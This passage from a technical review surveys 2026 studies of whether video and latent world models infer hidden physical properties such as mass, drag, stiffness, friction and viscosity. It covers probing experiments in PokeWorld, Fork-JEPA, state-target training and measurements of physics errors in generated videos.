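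A model can have the correct friction and still predict badly because it can't represent its effects. IMPULSE shows less about inferring physics from video, because V-JEPA 2 doesn't have to recognise how the block responded. The system instead calculates its summary from the block's measured positions, using a contact formula that matches the simulator.

### Newer language models

The language models in PhysVid date from 2024 and 2025. Several 2026 studies tested newer models, or trained older ones further, on related tasks.

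*PhyCo* (Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) briefly trained a small model from the Qwen2.5-VL family on simulated clips with yes-or-no questions about friction, bounciness, softness and force. The model reached about 85% accuracy. Some of the questions, such as whether an object moves in the direction of a force, can be answered without inferring a hidden property. Still, the result suggests that such models score poorly in PhysVid more because of their training than because of a fixed limit on what they can learn from motion.

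Lin, Zhange and Sun (2026), in *Analytic Dynamics*, tested GPT-5.5 on single images and Gemini 3.5 Flash on video of simulated jelly, plasticine and sand. Gemini correctly identified the material for 85% of the jelly objects, 83% of the plasticine and 33% of the sand. GPT-5.5 did so for 63%, 37% and 0%. Both estimated the jelly's stiffness poorly. The average error in the logarithm of stiffness was 2.163 for GPT-5.5 and 1.376 for Gemini, so even Gemini was typically off by a factor of at least four. A small video model that Lin and colleagues trained for the task, using only the objects' moving outlines, had an error of 0.175, a factor of at most 1.5. Its training and test clips came from the same simulator, an advantage that V-JEPA 2 lost on PhysVid's real videos.

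*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models can judge if a video obeys a physical law. In the friction videos, two blocks of different mass slide down opposite sides of a ramp and should arrive together. Gemini 3 Flash judged 84% of these correctly, but only 59% of the bounce videos, in which two balls should rebound to the same fraction of their drop heights. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50% on friction and 44% on bounce, and two Qwen models scored between 46% and 64%. Comparing two arrival times is easier than comparing two ratios of heights. Neither judgement requires a value for friction or bounciness, so a high score doesn't show that a model can estimate them.

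## A simulated finger pushing identical-looking objects

The probes on V-JEPA 2 measured what a trained readout can extract from a frozen model, but could not show whether the model's own predictions change when an object gets heavier or more slippery. Tan and colleagues tested both on the same models in PokeWorld, a simulated environment they first released in July 2026. A finger pushes one object around a flat arena. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness vary between episodes, but its appearance stays the same. The world models have only about five million parameters, so Tan and colleagues could retrain them from scratch many times and change one design choice at a time.

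### Where each property leaves its trace

In PokeWorld, the object's velocity v changes according to

m·dv/dt = f − γmv + w, with f = k·d^(3/2).

Here m is the mass, γ the drag coefficient and k the contact stiffness. The finger pushes with force f, which depends on how deeply it presses into the object (d), and w is the force from the arena's walls.

Once the finger stops touching an object, the object's mass cancels out of its equation of motion and its speed decays as v(t) = v(0)·e^(−γt), where γ is the drag coefficient. The glide therefore reveals drag but not mass. In this setup, γ ranges from 0.5 to 4 per second. After 0.8 seconds, an object with the lowest drag still has 67% of its speed and one with the highest has 4%. If both started at the same speed, the first has travelled 2.75 times as far.

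Mass affects how much a given push changes an object's velocity. Stiffness is harder to detect. Under this contact law, if we ignore damping and the force that drives the finger, the peak force in a collision grows as k^0.4 and the contact time shrinks by the same factor. The stiffest objects are 12 times as stiff as the softest, so they produce about 2.7 times the peak force for about 1/2.7 of the time. These effects cancel, so the object leaves at nearly the same speed.

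At each 0.05-second step, the simulator records a small greyscale image, the finger's position and velocity, and the force on the finger. The touch record includes the highest force within the step, because averaging would erase the peak that contains information about stiffness.

### What the sensors make recoverable

Before looking inside any world model, Tan and colleagues measured how well each property can be recovered from the sensor data. They trained a small recurrent network to estimate the properties directly from 16-step windows (0.8 seconds). The table shows its R² on new episodes, for windows in which the finger touches the object.

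| Evidence given to the estimator | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's path, taken from the images | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| The same, plus finger motion and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Object's exact state, plus finger motion and touch | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The probe score for drag is low on contact windows partly because few of them also contain a free glide. On pure glides, the estimator recovers drag almost perfectly from the images alone (0.99).

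### Prediction targets decide what is readable

Tan and colleagues then trained latent predictive models on 4,000 episodes. An encoder turns each step into a list of 128 numbers, called a representation, and a transformer combines these representations with the finger's actions. Small output networks, called heads, predict the representations 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. A term in the training loss keeps the representations spread out, so that the encoder can't succeed by giving every scene the same one.

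Six versions of the model share the same data and architecture and differ only in which sensor streams they receive and which they must predict in addition to future representations. Tan and colleagues froze each version and fitted a linear probe to its internal state. The table gives each probe's R² on the same kind of contact window as before, averaged over three training runs.

| Receives | Must also predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
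|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The probe finds no trace of stiffness in the state of the model in the second row, even though that model receives the full touch signal. The model in the fourth row has to predict touch without ever receiving it, and the probe recovers a good deal about stiffness from its state. Tan and colleagues also varied how heavily the training loss counts touch errors during contact. As they lowered that weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

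They attribute this to the squared error that the models minimise. The best prediction under squared error is the average outcome given what the model has stored, so storing a property reduces the error only if it shifts that average. Stiffness hardly changes where the object goes, so storing it barely helps a model that predicts only future scenes. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes an extreme case in which actions change only a small part of the picture, and an encoder can discard both the pusher and the objects and still meet its prediction objective.

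The 0.43 also shows that the recovery estimates are not an upper limit. The estimator scored −0.03 on stiffness when it had only the object's path from the images, but a world model that received only images and actions did far better, so stiffness was recoverable from the images. The estimator probably failed because the object's path leaves out the finger, which is visible in the images and whose slowing and pressing depth depend on stiffness.

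Mass is only weakly readable in every version, with scores of 0.13 to 0.29, compared with 0.71 for the estimator with all the sensors. Drag never scores above 0.14, compared with 0.41 for the estimator. The architecture allows higher scores. When Tan and colleagues trained a model to output the true values directly, the probe scores rose to 0.73 for mass, 0.46 for drag and 0.92 for stiffness. They also tried a nonlinear probe, in case the models encode the properties nonlinearly, but it did no better than the linear one. That check is weak, because the nonlinear probe scored 0.00 on mass for the images-only model, where the linear probe scored 0.13. A more flexible probe should do at least as well, so the nonlinear one probably wasn't trained well.

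How far ahead a model predicts also affects how well its representations capture position and velocity. With only a next-step head, the images-only model's representations gave the object's position with an R² of 0.05 and its velocity with 0.11. Adding heads for 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35. Three next-step heads with the same total weight in the loss reached only 0.34 and 0.18, so most of the gain comes from the longer horizon. An object's velocity hardly affects the next frame but strongly affects where the object is 16 frames later. With a weaker spreading term, next-step training alone gave an R² of 0.85 for position, but longer horizons still more than doubled the velocity score, from 0.30 to 0.64.

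### The check on real robots

RH20T is a public dataset of robot manipulation recorded with cameras and force sensors at the wrist. It has no labels for mass or friction, so Tan and colleagues tested whether force itself stays readable. They trained four versions of their model on 2,947 episodes from one robot arm and tested them on 12 tasks not in the training data.

| Receives | Must also predict | Force now | Force 0.4 s ahead |
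|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Nothing | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Image | Pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Image, pose, force | Nothing | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Image, pose, force | Pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Same inputs, no training | – | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The last row shows a network with random weights, which passes the force reading through almost intact. Training the same network to predict only the representations of future images destroyed that information, and adding force as a prediction target preserved it. The model that received and predicted force matched a network trained directly on the raw sensor history on future force (0.46).

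The real data confirm that a model can lose a signal it receives but doesn't have to predict. Predicting the signal from images was not enough for the model in the second row, which failed. Force is not a hidden property here, because the sensor measures it. A harder case is training a robot with touch and infrared signals as targets so that it can later work with only cameras, as in the pouring experiments in a later section.

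### Measuring use with a slope ratio

The slope ratio compares how much a model's forecast changes with a property and how much the true outcome does, as in the earlier puck example. Both slopes come from a regression that holds the starting state and the other properties constant:

S = (slope of the forecast)/(slope of the true outcome).

S is 1 if the model's forecast changes with the property as the physics does, 0 if the forecast doesn't change with the property, and negative if it changes in the wrong direction.

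A related test checks how well the model predicts the effect of an action. The model forecasts the outcomes of two action sequences from the same starting state, such as pushing the object and leaving the finger unpowered, and the simulator replays both. The difference between the two outcomes is the effect of the push. The test gives a slope ratio for that effect and an error, which is 0 for exact forecasts and 1 for a model that predicts no effect.

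### Used but hardly readable, readable but misused

For the model that receives and predicts every stream, the probe scored 0.12 on drag in contact windows. It scored much higher on pure glides, though still far below the estimator's 0.99. Even so, the model's forecasts of how far a gliding object will travel in the next 16 steps shortened with drag at almost exactly the true rate (slope ratio 1.04), although they were too short overall.

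The window shows the object slowing down, and a model can continue that slowing without storing drag in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In a different test, the window ended while the finger was still pushing the object, and the model had to forecast the glide after the finger withdrew. The slope ratio was about −0.03, although that window may reveal little about drag. The model follows drag when it is visible in the motion but doesn't carry that information over to a new motion, as it would need to with the curtain in Physion++.

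The opposite failure occurred in a model that Tan and colleagues built so that a probe could read the properties. They gave it the object's position and velocity along with the images, and trained it on extra targets from which each property can be calculated directly. For drag, the target is the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps of a glide, which equals −0.2γ. On pure glides, a probe read drag from this model almost perfectly, but the model predicted longer slides as drag rose, so a robot relying on it would expect a sticky object to slide further than a slippery one.

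The next table compares this model with a baseline trained without the extra targets and with a third model that received the true properties as inputs. The slope ratios and errors for mass and stiffness describe the effect of a push, and the slope ratio for drag describes the glide after a release.

| Property | Measure | Baseline | Extra targets | True values given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Probe R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
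| Mass | Slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mass | Error | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Stiffness | Probe R² | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness | Slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Stiffness | Error | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Drag | Probe R² | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag | Slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass almost five times as readable, but the forecasts show less than a quarter of the correct dependence on mass, and their error didn't fall. Stiffness is the exception, probably because these models had to predict the peak force, the only outcome that stiffness affects. For mass, all three models, including the one that received the exact mass, did worse than always predicting the average effect of a push, which would give an error of 0.51.

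### The test of the prediction head

Tan and colleagues suspected that the training objective of the forecasting head was the reason even a model given the true mass forecast a push so badly. To test this, they froze the models and trained new heads on 5,426 starting states, each with the simulated outcomes of both action sequences. Every head received the model's internal state, the current positions and velocities of the object and finger, and the planned actions. One kind of head learned to match the representation of the scene after each action sequence, and the other learned to match the effect of the push, meaning the difference in how far the object moved.

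| Head learns to match | Mass information | Baseline: slope ratio | Baseline: error | Extra targets: slope ratio | Extra targets: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future representations | Model's own | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Future representations | True values | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Effect of the push | Model's own | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Effect of the push | True values | 1.17 | 0.14 | 1.16 | 0.15 |

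Changing the objective cut the error of the model with extra targets from 0.34 to 0.19. Supplying the true properties without changing the objective cut it only to 0.33. In Jin and Chou's IMPULSE, the true physical values also improved forecasts only a little. Tan and colleagues conclude from these results that the head's objective limits the forecast of a new action more than the content of the representation does.

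That holds for the error but not for the use of mass. The baseline's error fell just as far, to 0.19, while its slope ratio stayed at 0.06, so a head can forecast pushes much better and still treat heavy and light objects alike. With the same objective, the slope ratio reached 0.60 only on the model whose state made mass readable. The head needed both a suitable objective and readable mass information to get the dependence on mass right.

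The remaining errors are large on the scale of the arena. The typical error was 0.088 units with the representation objective and 0.065 with the effect objective, while the object's radius is 0.09. PokeWorld doesn't test whether a model can choose actions, so it can't show whether one would act safely. But a robot relying on these forecasts would have to keep a pushed object well over half its radius from an edge to allow for a typical error.

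Part of the problem may be estimating the current state. When Tan and colleagues trained similar heads on future representations without directly giving them the positions and velocities of the object and finger, the errors were 0.66 to 0.71. Those heads apparently could not recover accurate positions and velocities from the model's internal state.

### Velocity as the missing piece

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) reached a similar diagnosis with well-known models on simple control tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. They call a model faithful if predicting from an encoded scene gives the same result as letting the scene evolve and then encoding it, and if two different physical states never share an encoding. To measure the first condition, they let a model predict encodings many steps ahead and compute R² against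 the encodings of what really happened.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of model, and none solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn from rewards, often performed well even though their predictions drifted within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with its predictions alone, performance dropped sharply on the pendulum and the cart-pole if the model had learned from images. A robot's success on a task is therefore weak evidence that its world model predicts the physics accurately.

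They found that positions were easy to decode from the models' representations and velocities were harder, especially in models trained on images. On the cart-pole, giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities raised the R² of its predictions ten steps ahead from 0.30 to 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a version that received the full physical state. The same change raised the R² of LeWorldModel, a small latent predictive model similar to those in PokeWorld, from 0.967 to 0.996. But LeWorldModel's reward rose only from 151 to 178, compared with 757 when it received the full state. DreamerV3's predictions got worse when it was given the true velocities.

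LeWorldModel can fail even when its input contains everything it needs, so missing information can't be the whole cause. In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with a scrambled version of the physical state that a suitable function could unscramble exactly. LeWorldModel solved the task with one layer of scrambling and failed with two. Tan and colleagues' argument about prediction targets explains why next-step training gives poor velocities, but not this failure. The pendulum, cart-pole and arm have fixed masses, so these results concern the visible state and its rate of change, not hidden properties.

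### One action per state

In *Two Actions from One State*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the training data. A recording shows only what happened after the action taken, not what would have happened after a different action in the same state. If the action depends on the state, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Suppose a demonstrator always pushes with strength a = 2s, where s describes the state, and the true outcome is y = s + 3a. The formulas y = 7s and y = 5s + a fit every recording just as well, so more recordings of the same demonstrator would not show which formula is right. At s = 1, all three give 7 for the recorded action of 2. But if a planner considers not pushing at all, the true outcome is 1, while the other formulas give 7 and 5.

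To remedy this, Wu and colleagues use Fork-JEPA, in which a simulator returns to a recorded state and runs a second action from it. Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels everything that depends on the state alone and leaves the effect of the difference between the actions, here 3(a − a′). They train the model to match this measured difference, to make its usual predictions, and to reconstruct the earlier state from the later one.

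On the navigation task TwoRoom, a probe recovered the physical state from LeWorldModel's predictions with an R² of 0.91, but its R² for the difference between two actions' outcomes was −0.10. Fork-JEPA raised the R² for this difference to 0.69. The same R² rose from 0.08 to 0.30 on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, and from 0.00 to 0.06 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Planning success on the cube task still rose from 66% to 80%. Some of that gain came from the reconstruction objective, which reached 72% on its own.

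The closest thing to a hidden property in the experiments is an arena with four invisible zones, where the same action moves the agent differently in each. LeWorldModel crossed between zones successfully in 35% of trials. Adding 60% more recordings raised this to 38%, while adding 1,024 pairs of alternative actions, about half a percent more data, raised it to 48%. The full method reached 68%.

Fork-JEPA's objective is close to the one that worked in PokeWorld, but the two studies differ on why it works. Tan and colleagues gave both kinds of head the same paired outcomes and found that the results depended on the objective. Wu and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the paired outcomes. In the zoned arena, matching the difference between outcomes succeeded in 48% of trials and matching each outcome separately in 42%. With the reconstruction objective added, the rates were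 68% and 67%. Lack of variety in the actions also doesn't explain PokeWorld's results well, because the finger moved partly at random. The studies may disagree because Tan and colleagues' head matched a physical distance, while Fork-JEPA matches a difference between representations, which also contain much information unrelated to how far the object moves.

### Training the missing state in

A simpler remedy is to make the model output the physical state during training, using labels from the simulator or the robot's own sensors. The 2026 studies of this idea seem to contradict each other. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu et al., 2026) reports large gains from training LeWorldModel to output the robot's joint angles, gripper state and hand pose from each image, and the change in joint angles from pairs of images. Success at reaching goals with a cube rose from 80.7% to 95.0% after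 brief training of the planner, and average success on three tasks with a real two-armed robot rose from 60.0% to 79.3%.

*JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from training a model to output object poses. Position became slightly more readable (R² rose from 0.978 to 0.991), but success on a set of tabletop tasks went from 53.6% to 53.7%. A version that had to predict the next physical state from the action did about as well, at 54.4%.

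Yan and colleagues' own ablation mostly resolves the contradiction. State targets alone, without the targets for changes in joint angles, gave 81.3%, barely above the unmodified model's 80.7%. The two planners also differ. Yan and colleagues' planner is a small network that maps the current and goal representations directly to an action without using the world model's predictions, so it benefits from any information that is easy to read from those representations. Wen and colleagues' planner searches through predicted futures, so it depends on accurate predictions. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) also plan through predictions. State targets alone raised their average success on four tasks only from 79.9% to 81.8%, with gains on two tasks and losses on the other two.

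Tying the predictions themselves to the physics did help Wen and colleagues. Their JEPA-x treats images and simulator states as two views of the same events and uses one predictor to forecast both. Each prediction must match the future in both views. Success rose to 78.2%, and the model needs only the camera after training. When the researchers paired each video with the wrong physical recording, success fell to 3.6%, so the gain depends on pairing them correctly.

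To separate the effect of a state target from that of extra training, Cheung and He continued training LeWorldModel for five epochs with the target and for five epochs without it (*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, 2026). On PushT, next-step prediction error fell by 42% with the target and 40% without it, and planning success rose by 3.6 percentage points with it and 4.9 without it, so the extra training accounted for the whole improvement. Across 15 later checkpoints, prediction error and planning success were uncorrelated (−0.01). The planning success of unmodified models varied by up to 26 points between evaluation runs, so the PushT gains that Wu and colleagues (two points) and Zeng and colleagues (one point) report could easily be chance.

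### Learning a property from several episodes

None of these state targets includes mass or friction. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (Dai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses hidden properties directly, without labels. Its method, SPRII, trains a model on pairs of episodes that share a property. The model learns to summarise both episodes similarly and to predict one using the summary of the other. A warehouse robot could collect such pairs by handling the same box twice.

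In PokeWorld, when paired episodes shared only mass, a linear probe recovered mass from the summaries with an R² of 0.53 and drag with an R² of 0.31. When the pairs shared both mass and drag, the R² for drag rose to 0.93 and the R² for mass fell to 0.07. Dai and colleagues' analysis of a simplified linear model suggests that this happens because a summary of limited size keeps whatever best combines predictive value with agreement between the episodes, so one property can crowd out another. These scores come from averages over many episodes of each object, so they aren't comparable with Tan and colleagues' scores.

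Dai and colleagues also tested separately whether the model used the summaries and whether they improved its forecasts. In PokeWorld, predictions responded more to mass after training on pairs that shared mass, and more to drag after training on pairs that shared both mass and drag, so the summaries influenced the forecasts. But forecasts made without the summary had lower errors in all five comparisons. In a second environment, with balls joined by springs, the summary cut the forecast error by 2.0% one step ahead and by 35.7% sixteen steps ahead. The benefit of remembering an object seems to depend on how far ahead the model must predict, as it did for velocity in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

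Unlike SPRII, Fork-JEPA and the effect objective in PokeWorld need a way to return to exactly the same state and try another action. A robot that has pushed a cup can only put it back approximately. Wu and colleagues simulated this imprecision by starting the second action from a slightly different state. With offsets up to 8.7 times the typical effect of an action, success in the zoned arena stayed within 7% of its value with exact returns, but the worst error in the predicted effects rose from 0.22 to 6.66. A planner that only ranks actions can tolerate such errors, but a safety filter that relies on the predicted size of an effect can't.

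## What video generators record and what they show

Tan and colleagues could compare what their models recorded with what they forecast, but the forecasts were lists of numbers. A video diffusion model's forecast is a video, so researchers can measure how fast a ball falls or how far a block slides in it. Simple probes on the internal states of these models can tell possible events from impossible ones and read the speed of a ball or the strength of gravity, but the videos often get gravity, friction and viscosity badly wrong. There is much less evidence that the internal states record hidden properties. The closest test, on DynamiCrafter, worked for friction in simulation but mostly failed on real clips.

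### Running a generator backwards

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probed small versions of three openly available generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. All three work on video that a separate network has compressed. At each step from noise to clean video, the generator calculates a velocity v, the direction in which the current mixture Z of noise and video should change, and the sampler moves the mixture a little way along it:

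Z(next) = Z(now) + Δt·v.

This process yields internal states only for videos that the generator produces. To test for physics, researchers need the internal states for a video they already know to be possible or impossible. Esmati and colleagues therefore compress a known video and run the steps in reverse, subtracting the velocity each time until only noise is left. An exact reversal would need the velocity at the point each step leads to, which is still unknown, so they use the velocity at the current point. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to the step size, and they take 100 steps. Running the generator forward from the recovered noise reproduces the original video with minor flaws.

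At each noise level, they save the output of each of the network's 28 to 30 blocks and average it over all patches of the video. For each block and noise level, they train a linear probe on 60% of the clips to label them possible or impossible, and test it on the other 40%.

### Possible and impossible events

The clips come from two benchmarks. In IntPhys, an object may vanish behind a screen, change shape while out of sight or reappear in the wrong place. InfLevel adds events such as objects floating without support or passing through each other. Halfway through the noise removal, the probes on Wan labelled 81.27% of clips correctly, against 71.36% for the large version of V-JEPA 2. On average over both benchmarks, all three generators scored higher than both sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE.

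V-JEPA's lead over video generators is less impressive than it looks, because each score is an average over all of a network's layers. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, layer-by-layer probes of V-JEPA 2 stayed near 50% accuracy on IntPhys for the first third of the network, then jumped to between 85% and 95%. A model that scored 50% in the first third of its layers and 82% in the rest would average 71%. In a different study, Wan's best block reached 88.9%, about as good as V-JEPA 2's best layers, although the two studies split their clips differently. Punzo and colleagues also probed both kinds of model and ranked V-JEPA first. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, Esmati and colleagues found that every model scored between about 55% and 68%, with generators and encoders roughly level.

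Probes on the compressed video, before it enters the generator, scored 50%, no better than guessing. The compressed video must still contain the physical information, because the generator receives nothing else about the clip, so the score shows only that a weighted sum of averaged patches can't find it. Whether a ball reappears in the right place, for example, depends on where it was several frames earlier, and averaging over the whole clip erases that. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the generator constructs the physical signal itself, as a by-product of learning to remove noise. But it evidently combines evidence already in the compressed video, from different places and moments, into a form that a simple probe can read.

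The signal is strongest at block 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX. In V-JEPA 2 it peaks in the middle third of the network and then weakens towards the output. In both kinds of model, a probe on the final layer would underestimate how much the network encodes.

### Spotting the impossible without knowing the weight

None of these judgements requires a model to know how heavy or slippery an object is. A ball can roll past but cannot vanish, whether it is made of lead or cork. A model could therefore score 100% on IntPhys without recording any object's mass.

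V-JEPA 2 represents motion and physical plausibility with largely separate features. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports that a ball's direction of motion becomes readable at the same depth in the network as the judgement of whether an event is possible. Yet only 7–13% of the features that carry this judgement overlap with those for direction, and less than 3% overlap with those for speed, which is no more than chance. Motion and plausibility do depend on some of the same attention heads. When the researchers stopped certain heads at that depth from attending to nearby moments, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9% and the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.83, while image classification dropped only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

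The generators show a similar separation. Wan was the best of the three at detecting impossible events but the worst at recording how fast a ball was thrown. Esmati and colleagues also used simple two-dimensional simulations in which the ball's starting position, velocity, mass and size are known. From clips of a thrown ball, linear probes recovered the starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three generators. For the starting velocity, R² was at least 0.99 in CogVideoX and LTX and 0.88 in Wan.

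Esmati and colleagues probed only position and velocity, which are directly visible in the frames. The simulator also supplied the mass, but a thrown ball's path wouldn't reveal it. The near-perfect scores show that the generators track motion accurately, which a model must do before it can infer a hidden property, but they don't show whether the generators can infer mass.

### What the generator adds to its input

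Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested which quantities can be read from a generator beyond what its input already reveals. They used larger models (5 to 14 billion parameters) and simulated 200 clips each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a thrown ball. They mixed random noise into each compressed clip and passed it through the network once, rather than running the generator backwards. Using only the patches around the object, they trained one linear probe on the network's activations and another on its input, which was the noisy clip and a clean first frame.

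The table shows the R² for each quantity when signal and noise are equally strong. The first number in each cell is for the activations and the second is for the input.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Strength of gravity on a thrown ball | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Launch angle of a thrown ball | 0.95 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
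| Angle between two balls' paths before they collide | 0.54 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Mass of a rolling ball | 0.96 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.57 |

Gravity is the most interesting result because the networks must have combined several frames to infer it. Its strength varied from clip to clip and appears only as a change in speed, which no single frame shows. The networks also store the result near the ball. When the probe on Wan averaged over the whole picture instead of the patches around the ball, its R² for gravity fell from 0.92 to 0.13.

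The activations' advantage over the input depends on the noise level. At the highest level, the noise has 10,000 times the power of the signal, and the input probe does no better than chance on any quantity. Probes on Wan's and CogVideoX's activations can already recover a rolling ball's speed and direction at this level, presumably because the network can pool faint traces from the whole clip. Open-Sora needs a much cleaner input. As the noise decreases, the input probe catches up on speed and direction but not on gravity or launch angle, where the activations still lead by 0.40 to 0.69 in all three models at the lowest noise level.

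The mass row is misleading because Kneifl and colleagues gave every ball the same density, so a bigger ball was always heavier and a probe could infer the mass from the ball's visible size. Averaged over the whole picture, Wan's input alone predicts the mass with an R² of 0.93. They chose this design because a video can't reveal an absolute mass. One could still test mass ratios with colliding balls of equal size and different density. Kneifl and colleagues leave friction, bounciness, stiffness and viscosity to later work.

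Probes also transfer poorly from one scene to another. When Kneifl and colleagues changed the floor, the camera angle, the object's shape or the number of balls and applied the old probes unchanged, 26 of 57 tests scored worse than guessing the average value. The activations still reflected the order of the values but not their absolute size. After the scale and offset were corrected with ten videos from the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora.

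### Friction and viscosity in generated videos

The probing studies use real or simulated clips as input. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, tests what generators show when they continue a scene themselves. Its Physics-IQ benchmark contains 66 physical events, each filmed twice from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. A model receives the first three seconds, or a single frame if it can't take video, and generates the next five seconds. The score compares the generated video with the real one on where, when and how much movement occurs, and on pixel differences. A score of 100 matches the agreement between two real recordings of the same event.

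The best of eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell them from real ones only 55.6% of the time. Sora's score is low partly because the benchmark penalises cuts to a different shot. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics, but with eight models a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current generators.

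A low Physics-IQ score doesn't show which quantity the model got wrong. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, measure the quantities directly. They film a steel block sliding down a ramp covered in wood, rubber, plastic or sandpaper, and a steel ball sinking through a tube of glycerine, corn syrup or honey. A generator continues the video from its opening, and software tracks the object. The block's acceleration a on a ramp at angle θ gives the friction coefficient:

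μ = (g·sin θ − a)/(g·cos θ).

The ball soon sinks at a constant speed, and the viscosity is inversely proportional to that speed. On real recordings, this method gives a gravitational acceleration of 9.78 m/s² and a honey viscosity of 13.82 Pa·s (true value 14.1). Large errors on generated videos therefore come from the generators.

In simulated ramp videos, the average error in the friction coefficient ranged from 0.217 for Cosmos-2.5, Nvidia's world model, to 0.436 for the commercial generator Kling 3.0. The true coefficients ranged from 0.22 for plastic to 1.06 for coarse sandpaper, so even the smallest average error is about as large as plastic's coefficient. Generators make unusual materials behave more like average ones, so plastic appears to have too much friction. If a video shows a coefficient of 0.44 when the true value is 0.22, an object on a level floor stops in half the real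 distance. A robot that trusted the video would expect the object to stop before an edge that it would actually slide over.

Viscosity is worse. The project's results page, *PerfectPhysics Challenge*, lists figures for Cosmos-Predict2.5:

| Quantity | True value | Generated videos (mean ± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, free fall | 9.81 m/s² | 3.99 ± 3.62 m/s² |
| Viscosity of honey | 13.61 Pa·s | 2.00 ± 1.19 Pa·s |
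| Viscosity of glycerine | 1.44 Pa·s | 1.26 ± 2.79 Pa·s |

Real honey is more than nine times as viscous as glycerine, but in the generated videos it is only 1.6 times as viscous. At the average generated viscosity, a ball sinks through honey almost seven times too fast. The average for glycerine is close to the real value, but the spread is twice the average, so a single video is almost useless for measuring viscosity. Upadhyay and colleagues also found that the generators correctly ranked very different surfaces, such as rubber and plastic, but did barely better than chance on most pairs of liquids.

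A single error in playback speed can't explain both the weak gravity and the thin honey in the generated videos. Acceleration grows with the square of the playback speed, so a correct fall played at 64% speed would give the 3.99 m/s² in the table. But slow motion would also make the ball sink too slowly and the honey look too thick, whereas the generated honey is too thin.

Some generators also lack the information they need. The Cosmos models continue a short video, whose opening motion may reveal the property, while the other generators in WorldBench start from a single picture. A picture of a ramp shows the material but not its friction, so these models can only guess the friction from appearance. Missing information doesn't explain their poor results on gravity, which is the same in every scene. On simulated free falls, five of the six picture-based generators produced accelerations between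 −0.23 and 1.23 m/s².

### Do repeated videos match the odds?

When the evidence leaves an outcome open, one accurate-looking video isn't enough. Suppose a push would save a robot effort worth 5 points but has a one in ten chance of knocking a cup off the table, which loses 100 points. The expected loss is 10 points, more than the 5 gained, so the robot shouldn't push. A generator that always shows the most likely outcome would show a safe push in all 50 of 50 videos, making the expected loss look like zero.

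Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, test whether generators get such odds right. They gave 11 current generators the same starting picture and instruction 50 times for each of 50 scenes. In half of the scenes, such as a coin toss or a spinning wheel, the true odds are known. They compare the observed shares p with the true shares q using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |p − q|.

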